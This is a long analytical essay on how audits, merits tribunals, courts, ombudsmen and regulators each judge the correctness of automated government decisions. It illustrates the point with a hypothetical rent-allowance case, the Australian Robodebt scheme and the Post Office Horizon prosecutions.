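# Technical audit and judgement of correctness: how regulators of automated decision systems should divide authority

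## What audits, appeals and regulators each decide

Automated decision systems are computer programs that public bodies and companies use to decide, or help staff decide, who receives a benefit, what grade a pupil gets, which treatment an insurer pays for or whether a post stays online. Some do simple arithmetic on government records, and others are statistical models trained on past cases. Outsiders check these systems mainly through technical audits and adjudication. In a technical audit, an examiner uses documents, test inputs, outcome data or the code to study how the system works and how often it errs. In adjudication, a court or tribunal hears the people affected and gives a binding ruling on one dispute. Legislatures tend to give these two jobs to different bodies, but they have also created ombudsmen and regulators whose powers overlap with both.

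A hypothetical case illustrates how the roles of these bodies differ. Ruth Hall, a care worker whose shifts change weekly, applies to a public housing agency for a rent allowance. By statute, applicants qualify if their income averaged $400 a week or less over the 26 weeks before they applied. The agency's program collects payroll records, averages the latest four weeks and compares the result with the limit. Hall's records show $410, $430, $450 and $510, an average of $450, so the program refuses her application.

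Two more facts come out later. Hall's employer had credited her with $60 that belonged to a colleague, so her true pay in the last of those weeks was $450. She had also worked few hours in the winter, so she averaged $360 over the full 26 weeks.

### Five senses of "correct"

The agency's managers approved a written specification that sets a four-week average, and the program computed that average without error. The refusal therefore conforms to the specification, and a software tester who had only the specification would pass it.

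It fails on input facts, because the payroll record was $60 too high. Correcting the record would have lowered Hall's four-week average to $435, which is still over the limit. A data error in a file is therefore not necessarily the cause of a wrong decision.

Statistical accuracy concerns the whole run of decisions, and measuring it requires choosing a standard to compare them with. Suppose the agency draws 1,000 past decisions and asks caseworkers to redo them by hand from the office manual, which contains the same four-week rule. They agree with the program 990 times, mostly because they and the program follow the same manual. Now suppose that lawyers redo the 1,000 cases using the statutory 26 weeks. Most applicants earn about the same every week, so the program still matches in 930 cases. But 60 of the 70 mismatches fall among the 200 applicants with irregular hours. Their error rate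 is 30 per cent, against little more than 1 per cent for everyone else. The agency could truthfully announce 93 per cent accuracy, but Hall could learn almost nothing about her own case from that figure. The agency also could not infer its error rate from the share of challenged decisions that reviewers reverse (the overturn rate), because that share depends on who challenges.

A decision is legally correct if the law allows it on the true facts. Hall averaged $360 over the period that counts, so she qualifies, and the refusal would be wrong even if the four-week calculation were improved.

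The last sense, the best choice, applies only where the law leaves a choice. Suppose the agency may also pay up to eight weeks of arrears to someone who had good reason for applying late, and Hall applied six weeks late because she was in hospital. An official could lawfully award six weeks, three, or perhaps none. People can argue about which is best, but no record or calculation settles it. The program never reached this question because it stopped at the income test.

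### Three depths of audit

Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* (2022) is not policy, but it offers a useful way to sort audits, by how much access the auditor has to the system.

In a governance audit, the auditor mostly reads policies, impact assessments, records of who approved what, and perhaps figures on how often human overseers accept the program's recommendation. This requires the organisation's paperwork and some staff time, but no access to code. It can prove whether the organisation followed the procedures it was required to follow. In Hall's case it could do more, because the specification states the four-week rule in plain words. An auditor who compared the specification with the statute would find the mismatch in an afternoon,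 but one who checked only for the managers' signatures would miss it.

An empirical audit examines a system's inputs and outputs. Auditors can run test data through the system if the operator cooperates, or pose as users if it doesn't. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority posed as users when it created digital avatars to learn whether online gambling adverts reached children. Auditors can also compare predictions with events, as the American news organisation ProPublica did when it checked the reoffending rates predicted by a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS against what happened over two years. An auditor of the housing program could submit several hundred made-up applications, all with the same 26-week income, half with steady pay and half with irregular pay, and count the refusals in each group. A gap would prove that the program treats the two groups differently. It generally wouldn't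 show why, so the forum suggests that regulators could treat such a test as a first step.

At the deepest level, auditors inspect the data, the source code and the method. For a trained model, they also inspect the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. They may interview developers and run simulations. The forum uses "technical audit" only for this level, although the term often covers all three levels. The main difficulty is getting access, which regulators can sometimes compel but academics and journalists usually have to do without.

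An inspector of the housing program would find the line that sets the averaging window to four. The inspector could also use formal verification, a method of proving mathematically that code meets its specification, to show that the program never departs from that rule. This would be excellent evidence of conformity, but it would also establish that the program applies the wrong rule every time. The inspection would not detect the stray $60, because that mistake happened in the employer's payroll office.

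Even a thorough auditor cannot vouch for every output. The forum notes that nobody can test all possible inputs and that test conditions differ from live ones. It adds that when a system learns from data, auditors can offer only statistical measures of performance, which may no longer hold after the operator retrains the model, as some operators do weekly or even daily. These problems affect a fixed formula like the housing agency's much less than they affect a trained model.

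Choosing a standard is a problem for both. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation that typically tests compliance with standards fixed in advance. Hall's refusal passes if the standard is the agency's specification but fails if it is the statute. People the forum consulted found many existing standards too vague to test against, and the forum concluded that without agreed standards an auditor can give advice but not assurance. Verma and colleagues also list poor documentation and missing logs among the obstacles. If the agency had not kept the payroll figures it used on the day, an auditor might be unable to reconstruct Hall's refusal.

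The forum also heard a complaint that little may happen after an audit because the people affected have no way to seek redress. An auditor can prove that the program wrongs applicants with irregular pay, but Hall still has no allowance, and nobody with the power to decide her claim has ruled that she is entitled to one.

### Merits review and the "correct or preferable" decision

A tribunal with the power of merits review is best placed to give Hall that ruling. It decides the case afresh and may replace the original decision. Australia has the best-known general tribunal of this kind, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The Tribunal describes its job as taking a fresh look at the facts, law and policy, along with any new information. It can hear a case only if legislation allows it to, as more than 400 Acts and instruments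 do.

Under the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), a person whose interests the decision affects starts the case. The agency must generally hand over its reasons and the relevant documents. The rules of evidence do not bind the tribunal, so Hall could bring payslips, bank statements and a letter from her employer. One member usually sits, but the president may appoint two or three if the issue is complex or a member has relevant expertise. The members may use every power and discretion that the original decision-maker had. Unless they dismiss the application, they must affirm, vary or set aside the decision, and the result binds the agency. If they set it aside, they either substitute their own decision or send the matter back to the agency.

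Under the same Act, the agency must help the tribunal to reach the "correct or preferable" decision. Kirby's *Administrative Review on the Merits* (1980) traced the first version of that phrase to *Re Becker*, a 1977 deportation case in which Justice Brennan, the old tribunal's president, asked whether the minister had made the "right or preferable" decision.

The Federal Court of Australia settled the test on 3 May 1979 in *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*. The minister had ordered the deportation of Drake, a non-citizen, after a criminal conviction, and the tribunal had upheld the order. The judges sent the case back because the tribunal had not made an independent assessment. They held that its task was to find the correct or preferable decision on the material before it. Tribunal members could give weight to a lawful government policy, but had to do more than check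 whether the minister had followed it. At the tribunal's second hearing, Justice Brennan affirmed the order, and the government deported Drake.

The same reasoning applies readily to software, with the specification taking the place of the policy. A tribunal that checked only whether the program had averaged four weeks as designed would repeat the mistake in *Drake*.

The Queensland Law Handbook (2022) explains "correct" as correct in law, and "preferable" as the decision that best reflects the merits of the alternatives open to the decision-maker. Hall's income test has a correct answer, which is that she qualifies. More than one award of arrears would be lawful, so the tribunal has to decide which is preferable, and it may award six weeks even though an official could lawfully have chosen three.

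Whether a tribunal deciding a case afresh can consider events since the original decision depends on the statute. In *Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008), a migration agent had lost his registration in 2003 for breaching a code of conduct. By the time the tribunal decided his case, he had worked under supervision for two years with no evidence of new breaches. The tribunal took this into account and replaced the cancellation with a caution. The High Court of Australia held that the tribunal could consider the later events, because the statutory question was whether he was fit to give immigration assistance, and the statute did not limit that question to a particular date. Where a statute does tie the question to a date, the tribunal has to respect it. So Hall could produce newly found payslips from the 26 weeks, but a pay rise since then would be irrelevant.

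Justice Kiefel, with a second judge agreeing on the evidence question, rejected the argument that the tribunal must first find an error. The tribunal considers for itself what the decision should be. She added that it may gather evidence about the decision under review, but that these powers do not make it a general investigator. By extension, a tribunal hearing Hall's case could ask for the specification behind her refusal, but could not open an inquiry into other people's refusals.

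Kirby thought the tribunal's fact-finding was one of its great strengths. Officials work from files that may be incomplete, garbled or out of date, while a tribunal can summon witnesses and have them cross-examined. He was just as clear that no government could give every decision such a costly hearing, and that an official with a large caseload cannot replicate one.

### Legality review

A court conducting legality review decides the narrower question of whether the decision was lawfully made. An Australian visa applicant who loses before a merits tribunal can then go to court, but has to show that the decision is invalid, as a judge explains in the Federal Court of Australia's *Seeing Migration Cases Through One Judge's Spectacles*.

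In England and Wales this is judicial review. The person challenging the decision starts the claim and needs the court's permission for a full hearing. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025*, the claimant must then show that the public body acted unlawfully. Judges usually work from written evidence and allow cross-examination only exceptionally. When the parties dispute a basic fact, the judge usually leaves it to the original decision-maker. If the judge must resolve it and the written evidence conflicts, the judge may have to treat the fact as unproved.

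Hall would probably lose on the $60. She would have a strong case on the four-week rule, because judges decide what a statute means. They would not set a figure for her arrears. Where a decision rests on expertise, they often defer to the specialist's judgement unless it is shown to be unreasonable.

Winning would not bring Hall the allowance directly either, because the court would normally quash the refusal and tell the agency to decide again in line with the judgment. The court can substitute its own decision only if the original came from a court or tribunal, the error was one of law, and only one outcome was possible without that error. Although Hall's entitlement is a matter of arithmetic, the agency would have to recalculate it because a housing agency is neither a court nor a tribunal.

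### Ombudsmen and regulators

Ombudsmen investigate maladministration, meaning fault in how a public body did its work, such as delay, lost papers or unanswered letters. Under the UK's *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967*, which covers central government, a member of the public who claims to have suffered injustice through maladministration complains in writing to a member of the House of Commons, who refers the complaint to the ombudsman. The ombudsman can then call for files, question officials and make recommendations, but nobody can enforce them. According to the foreword to Richard Kirkham's survey of the office's first forty years, the lack of enforcement has not significantly impeded its work.

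The more important restriction is on judging correctness. The *Joint Working Manual* of the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO), which handles complaints about English councils, says that an ombudsman may not question the merits of a discretionary decision that a body took without fault. The Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration* adds that an ombudsman who finds no maladministration may not give any view on whether the decision was right. It would be fault for the agency to leave Hall's payslips unopened for two months. But if an official read everything carefully and allowed her three weeks of arrears, the ombudsman must leave the award alone, even if it looks mean.

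Clinical judgement is an exception. In this one field, statute allows the health service ombudsman, a non-specialist body, to question the merits of specialists' decisions. The LGSCO manual notes that staff will sometimes need clinical advice before they can do so.

Regulators usually start by examining the system. A data protection authority can investigate before anyone like Hall complains. It can demand documents, run or commission an audit, and rule on whether the operator has broken data protection law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum stresses that its members look at the whole process around an algorithm, including any human check before the final decision. A regulator's order binds the operator, subject to appeal. But a regulator could establish that the housing program uses unreliable payroll data on thousands of people without working out what the agency owes Hall.

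### Remedies

The same finding can leave Hall in very different positions, depending on what the body that made it may order.

| Remedy | Who can usually give it | What it would mean for Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Ombudsman or auditor | The agency is asked to apologise, pay or look again, and may decline |
| Stay (a pause while a case is pending) | Tribunal or court | Little, since pausing a refusal pays no rent; far more for a tenant whose existing allowance the agency has stopped |
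| Set aside, or quash | Tribunal or court | The refusal loses its force and her application is open again |
| Remit | Tribunal or court | The agency decides again, this time over 26 weeks |
| Substitute | Merits tribunal; a court only rarely | The tribunal grants the allowance and fixes the arrears |
| Correction of the system | Regulator with that power | Later applicants get the 26-week rule, while her own refusal may stand |
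| Re-examination of past decisions | Regulator with that power, or the agency by choice | The agency reworks old refusals, hers among them |
| Suspension of the system | Regulator with that power | Officials decide by hand until someone repairs the program |

The last three remedies apply to the whole system, so they affect people who never complained. Suspension protects the next irregular earner but delays the cases of steady earners, which the program nearly always gets right.

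Court and tribunal decisions can also affect other cases, though less directly. A judgment that the 26-week period is mandatory applies to every applicant. In claims begun since July 2022, English judges may also postpone a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. A delay could give an agency time to repair a faulty rule before thousands of old decisions become invalid. When deciding later cases, members of the Australian tribunal must consider some decisions of its guidance and appeals panel.

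In dividing these powers, governments have given very different answers to three questions. The first is whether an oversight body should judge correctness at all and, if so, in which sense. A body that could only check conformity would have passed Hall's refusal, while one that could choose her arrears would be doing part of the agency's job. The second is what an audit can establish by itself, and what someone with legal authority must still decide after the auditor reports. The third is when a regulator should be able to change an output itself instead of ordering the operator to decide again.

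## Robodebt: a review that called debts accurate and left their legality to a tribunal

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government made the opposite mistake to the housing agency's. Welfare law assessed a recipient's income each fortnight, but officials built a program that averaged it over periods of up to a year. They named it the Online Compliance Intervention, and journalists called it Robodebt. The scheme raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor and then a part-time member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that the averaging was unlawful.

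### How averaging produced a debt

Centrelink, the payments arm of the Department of Human Services, worked out unemployment and student benefits each fortnight from the earnings that recipients reported. The tax office's records were coarser, giving the employer's figure for the year's pay and the dates of the job. Comparing the two turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that a compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could use an annual average only after trying every other way to find the actual income, and the department's guidelines warned them that averaging might produce a wrong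 debt.

Robodebt made that last resort routine. The department stopped asking employers for records and relied on the people it suspected of owing money to provide them. The system sent each person a letter with the tax-office figure, asking them to confirm or correct it online. If they didn't reply, left gaps or confirmed only the annual total, the system spread the pay evenly over the dates the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and billed the person for the difference. The department expected to run about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17.

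A simplified example shows the effect, using round numbers instead of the real payment rates. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then gets no more shifts and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer still lists her as an employee, so the tax office has a record of A$26,000 in earnings and employment dates that cover the whole year. Suppose recipients may earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls (the free area) and then lose 50 cents of benefit for every extra dollar they earn (the taper).

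The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It subtracts the A$150 free area, halves the remaining A$850 and calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, even though the program followed its instructions correctly. If she had entered her actual pay for each fortnight, the same code would have returned a debt of zero.

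Averaging could also help people who had concealed income. If the same worker had claimed benefit during the 13 fortnights when she was earning A$2,000, the taper would have cut her payment by up to A$925 a fortnight, but the program would have charged her only A$425.

Most recipients did not have the steady pay that averaging assumes. Carney cites departmental data in which fewer than one in ten had stable fortnightly incomes. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed similar data for the later Royal Commission. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he also found that many recipients were on benefit for only part of a year, like the worker in the example.

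The legal objection, set out in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018), was that a welfare debt exists only if the Social Security Act creates one, and the Act has no provision that creates a debt out of a data mismatch. The department had to show that it had paid someone more than they were entitled to. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the department needed evidence of what the person had earned in particular fortnights. An annual average is evidence of that only if the person's pay never changed. The department also could not shift the burden of proof to recipients by treating someone as owing money because they could not find a payslip from 2010.

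### What the Ombudsman examined

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017, and Glenn opened an investigation on his own initiative. His staff visited the department, received several briefings, read project documents and the business rules for the calculation, and investigated individual complaints. Under the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's scheme, this was mostly a governance audit. Glenn did not describe running test cases through the program or sampling past debts, but he suggested that the department test a sizeable sample itself.

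In April 2017 he reported that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to [the department] at the time". He also judged that the business rules accurately captured the requirements of legislation and policy. Three paragraphs later he wrote that the Social Security Act assessed income by the fortnight and that annual tax data was not detailed enough for this. He therefore had the main elements of Carney's argument but did not conclude that an averaged debt might have no legal basis.

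By "accurate", Glenn meant that the program calculated correctly from whatever data it had been given. This standard tests conformity to specification and allows for missing data, but it falls far short of legal correctness, as complaints in his own report show. He described five people whose debts totalled A$16,211. After they supplied payslips or other details and staff reassessed the debts, they owed A$1,210 between them. One, a security guard, had confirmed the tax-office figure online because it was the right total for the year. The program billed him for A$3,777, but he owed nothing. These complaints can't establish an error rate for the whole scheme, but they show how a debt could pass Glenn's test and be almost entirely false.

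A dispute about a 20 per cent figure made the scheme's real error rate harder to see. About a fifth of the people who received a letter explained the discrepancy and owed nothing, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn rightly rejected the label, because the letter was only a request for an explanation and the old manual checks had ended the same way in 17 to 25 per cent of cases. But under the manual system, officers had generally checked the remaining cases against fortnightly payroll records. Under Robodebt, the remaining cases included people who had never seen the letter and whose pay nobody had checked. The important number was the share of wrong debts in that group. When Glenn asked, the department said it had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low.

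Four of his staff explained their approach that July in a conference paper, *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues). They repeated that the debt decisions were accurate given the tax-office data, but acknowledged that the information used in the calculation was "qualitatively different" from what officers had once collected. The department had chosen to accept an approximate figure instead of compelling employers to supply an exact one, and a correct debt now depended on the recipient being ready, willing and able to enter old pay records. The staff had therefore concentrated on whether people could understand and use the system.

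This is a sensible way to choose topics for a usability review, but it assumes that the department could lawfully treat an unanswered letter and an annual total as proof of a debt. In his eight recommendations, Glenn likewise asked for clearer letters, a better explanation of averaging, more help for vulnerable people and an evaluation before the scheme grew. He did not tell the department to stop averaging or to get outside legal advice. The department accepted all eight recommendations. Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), a follow-up by Glenn's successor Michael Manthorpe, praised the department's "significant progress".

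### The missing answer on legality

Glenn's draft raised doubts about the scheme's legality, but the final version left them out. He testified in March 2023 that his team was concerned but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view" (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023). He did not think the material allowed him to declare the scheme lawful or unlawful, so he chose not to comment.

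Glenn could have referred the department to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and he told the inquiry he would have done so had he known then what he knew now. Without a referral, the tribunal would consider the law only when an individual debtor appealed. He also said he should have stated plainly that his report did not deal with legality, so that nobody could read too much into it.

People did read too much into it. Officials later told a minister that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) still summarised the 2017 review as determining that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative requirements. That is a fair reading of what Glenn wrote about the business rules, even if he never meant to rule on averaging.

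Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, partly defends his choice, agreeing that the office deserved strong criticism but asking whether its silence on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. An ombudsman with an unresolved doubt has reason to be careful, since a wrong declaration could stop a lawful program. But Glenn did not need to settle the law to publish the doubt. He came close to publishing one about a smaller matter, the 10 per cent recovery fee that the department automatically added to some debts. He wrote that only the courts could say whether the department's safeguards did enough to protect the discretion to waive the fee. He wrote nothing similar about the averaging that produced the debts.

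### Why the tribunal did not fill the gap

Carney first ruled averaging unlawful at the tribunal in March 2017, the month before Glenn's report came out. His ruling was a complete remedy for the person in front of him, but it did very little for anyone else.

Few debtors appealed to the tribunal. Carney (2023), in *Unraveling Robodebt*, estimated that it dealt with 0.05 per cent of the unlawful debts. Debtors had to go through up to two internal reviews before reaching it. Many had lost their payslips or could not get help from a former employer, and Carney thought that many paid because they assumed Centrelink knew what it was doing.

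Carney put the number of rulings against Robodebt at 220. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme counted 431 decisions in which members were not satisfied with debts calculated by averaging, and another 114 that accepted the method. Even if each of these 545 decisions concerned a different unlawful debt, they would cover only about 7 debts in 10,000.

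The overturn rate was also misleading, because it could make the program appear to have survived most challenges. The Australian Greens' *A third of appeals over robo-debts have debts aside by AAT* (2018) published figures given to a Senate committee, which showed that the tribunal had decided 416 first appeals by March 2018. It set aside 141 debts (34 per cent), changed 10 and left 265 unchanged. Some of the 265 may have rested on payslips by the time of the hearing. But the Commission found that in the 114 decisions that accepted averaging, members had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make it unlawful. People with the same legal argument could therefore win or lose depending on which member heard their case.

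Members had no easy way to learn of each other's reasoning, because the tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the results. The department could have appealed to a second tier, where decisions were public, but it never challenged the adverse rulings. It cancelled or recalculated the debt in question and went on averaging everyone else's income. Carney noted in 2018 that US lawyers call this administrative non-acquiescence. He also accused the department of breaching its duty to act as a model litigant, because it kept defending debts before the tribunal without telling all the members about earlier rulings.

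The department did not have to apply the reasoning in a first-tier ruling to the next debtor. The Federal Court later said that much of the hardship was avoidable. It said that the government should have heeded the tribunal's decisions or, if it disagreed, appealed so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now quotes that passage to agencies.

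### The end of averaging

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the following year he publicly criticised the scheme. His criticism and another adverse ruling prompted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm advised in an August 2018 draft that the averaging was not permitted. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings.

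The Ombudsman had a second chance to address legality in early 2019, when Manthorpe's draft follow-up included a section on it. The secretary of the Department of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and urged him to remove the section because a court case was pending. Manthorpe removed it on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the secretary that the woman bringing the case had good prospects, but the secretary did not correct the earlier assurance to Manthorpe. The Commission called that assurance misleading.

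The woman, Madeleine Masterton, had asked the Federal Court in February to review her debt. The department cancelled it in May, shortly before the hearing, which left the court with no dispute to decide. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. Officials cut her debt to zero as well but would not pay interest on the money they had taken from her, so her case continued. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that the averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same month.

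The government closed the scheme in June 2020. Carney puts the first round of repayments and cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million.

### Deception or divided authority

In July 2023 the Royal Commission, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported on how the scheme had lasted so long. Holmes concluded that Glenn's investigation had done "more harm than good" because it gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant* reports that she found at least seven grounds on which Glenn should have doubted the scheme's legality, most importantly that his own staff did not believe the department's legal advice. Glenn could have consulted the government's lawyers, formally recommended that the department get outside advice,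 or at least kept the draft wording.

The officials dealing with the Ombudsman had also misled him. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official there, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. Officials later gave the advice to his office but falsely said that the proposal had since been changed. They withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same.

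The National Anti-Corruption Commission re-examined these events and reported in March 2026 that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding about Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, for misleading officials at the other department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for a Cabinet committee. It cleared the other four people whom Holmes had referred, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because important admissions could not be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

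The deception mattered. Louise Macleod, a senior member of the 2017 team and a co-author of the conference paper, looked at the withheld documents during the Royal Commission. She said if the office had received that legal advice at the time, it would have publicly called on the government to scrap the scheme. She was speaking with hindsight, but Glenn had stayed silent mainly because his staff could not reach a firm view, and the documents would probably have given them one.

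But it does not explain everything. Glenn had the text of the Act, the department's warnings about averaging and five case studies in which debts had collapsed. Manthorpe had written a section on legality, then agreed to delete it. Both men needed an independent legal opinion rather than an understanding of the code, and a non-specialist body can obtain such an opinion as easily as anyone else.

The scheme could survive the tribunal's rulings without anyone lying about the law. The department could accept each loss, pay or cancel that person's debt and carry on, while the tribunal kept its reasons private. Deception by officials kept the Ombudsman in doubt about the scheme's legality, but the arrangement would have been weak even if they had been more candid. The Ombudsman could see the whole scheme but had no duty to pass on a legal question he could not answer, and the tribunal could answer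 it only for one debtor at a time. This division of authority seems the deeper fault, because it allowed the scheme to run for another two and a half years while the Ombudsman remained in doubt.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address one of these two problems. To make it harder to mislead the Ombudsman, Holmes proposed a statutory duty on agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to assist an investigation. She also wanted the Ombudsman to have stronger powers to obtain information, modelled on the Auditor-General's, and a log to be kept of the office's communications with the agency. Another recommendation would preserve the Ombudsman's power to refer questions to the new tribunal but would not make referral a duty, so an ombudsman in Glenn's position could again decide not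 to refer.

Holmes recommended that the tribunal publish first-instance welfare decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy. The departments would need systems for identifying such decisions and bringing them to senior officials. If these rules had existed in March 2017, Carney's first ruling might have reached other tribunal members, welfare lawyers and the Ombudsman within weeks. She did not propose that one ruling automatically bind the department in every similar case. Publication would make it embarrassing to ignore the tribunal, but an agency willing to accept the criticism could still do so.

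Two recommendations deal with automation itself. In the first, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. People would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In the second, she asked it to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit the technical aspects of automated decisions and their impact on fairness, bias and usability.

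The recommendation does not include legality among the things the auditor should check. An audit body that kept to that remit could have repeated much of Glenn's review, with better testing, and reported that averaging was unfair to people with irregular incomes. Someone would still have had to say that the debts were unlawful, and the recommendation does not specify who should receive the auditor's findings. Publishing the business rules would help more with legality, since any welfare lawyer could have compared Robodebt's rules with the Act.

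In November 2023 the government accepted 49 of the recommendations in full and all but one of the rest in principle. By 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The Ombudsman's office has become more willing to judge legality, and in August 2025 it reported that the government was running an automated compliance system for job seekers contrary to law.

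## Post Office Horizon: courts that trusted computer records without technical evidence

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, was ordinary software supplied by the computer company Fujitsu, with no artificial intelligence. Its errors were software faults, and the people they harmed could not see the records that would have exposed them. In Robodebt, by contrast, anyone could have found the error by comparing the program's rules with the Act. Courts had full authority to decide whether money was missing from a branch, but they usually accepted Horizon's figures. They convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the public inquiry's first report, as summarised in The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

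### How a shortfall became a crime

Sub-postmasters ran local branches as self-employed agents. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's. If they had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference. A sub-postmaster who disputed the figure could ring a helpline, but still had to complete the accounts to keep trading.

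A fault named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington shows how a shortfall could appear when no money was missing. In 2015 a sub-postmistress was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. She therefore appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 duplicated deliveries in its records over five years, most of which staff had corrected at the time.

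Jo Hamilton ran a village branch in Hampshire. A shortfall of about £2,000 in her accounts doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions, and it eventually reached £36,000. A Post Office investigator reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, because she had signed accounts that she knew did not match her cash, and the prosecution dropped the theft charge. Many others made similar pleas, so no court tested the figures used against them.

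The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as English law allows private prosecutions. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that it secured convictions against over 700 sub-postmasters. In these cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also controlled access to the computer evidence.

### The presumption that a computer was working

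English courts had long presumed that a mechanical instrument was in working order unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove in every speeding case that the speedometer worked. Parliament reversed the presumption for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

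In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the commission's consultation. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000, just as the Horizon prosecutions were starting. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that the old presumption then applied to computers again.

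A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution must then prove to the criminal standard that it was working correctly. The threshold for raising the doubt is low in principle, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*.

In practice, the bar for challenging the computer evidence was very high, because Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Its engineers kept a Known Error Log and a separate file of support tickets, in which they recorded problems and discussed the causes. A sub-postmaster facing a shortfall had only a screen and some printouts. Defendants usually had to explain what was wrong with the system to get the engineers' records, but they needed those records to explain it. *Presumption that computers are reliable*, a briefing by computing and legal experts, describes the challenge as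 frequently insurmountable where a substantial institution runs the system.

At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra had more help than most defendants because she had her own computing expert, Charles McLachlan. He suggested several ways in which Horizon might have gone wrong, but he never received the records he needed to check whether any of them had happened. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of stealing £74,000, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that Jenkins had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

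Green's view that the prosecutions might well have gone differently under section 69 is plausible, but the section was weaker than it looks. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no computing expertise to vouch for a shop's till records because she was familiar with how the system worked. The Post Office could probably have found a Fujitsu employee to do the same for Horizon. A defence lawyer could then have asked that witness what was in the error log, but only if the lawyer knew the log existed. Section 69 would rightly have put the burden on the Post Office, but it would not have given defendants the means to check whether the Post Office had met it.

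### How a judge assessed the software

The engineers' records came out through a civil group action against the Post Office, in which Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants. The judge, Peter Fraser, held a separate trial in 2019 on how reliable Horizon was. Fraser had experience of technology disputes but was a lawyer, not a software engineer. The judgment of the High Court (2019) in *Bates v Post Office* is a good example of what a non-specialist can work out with enough evidence.

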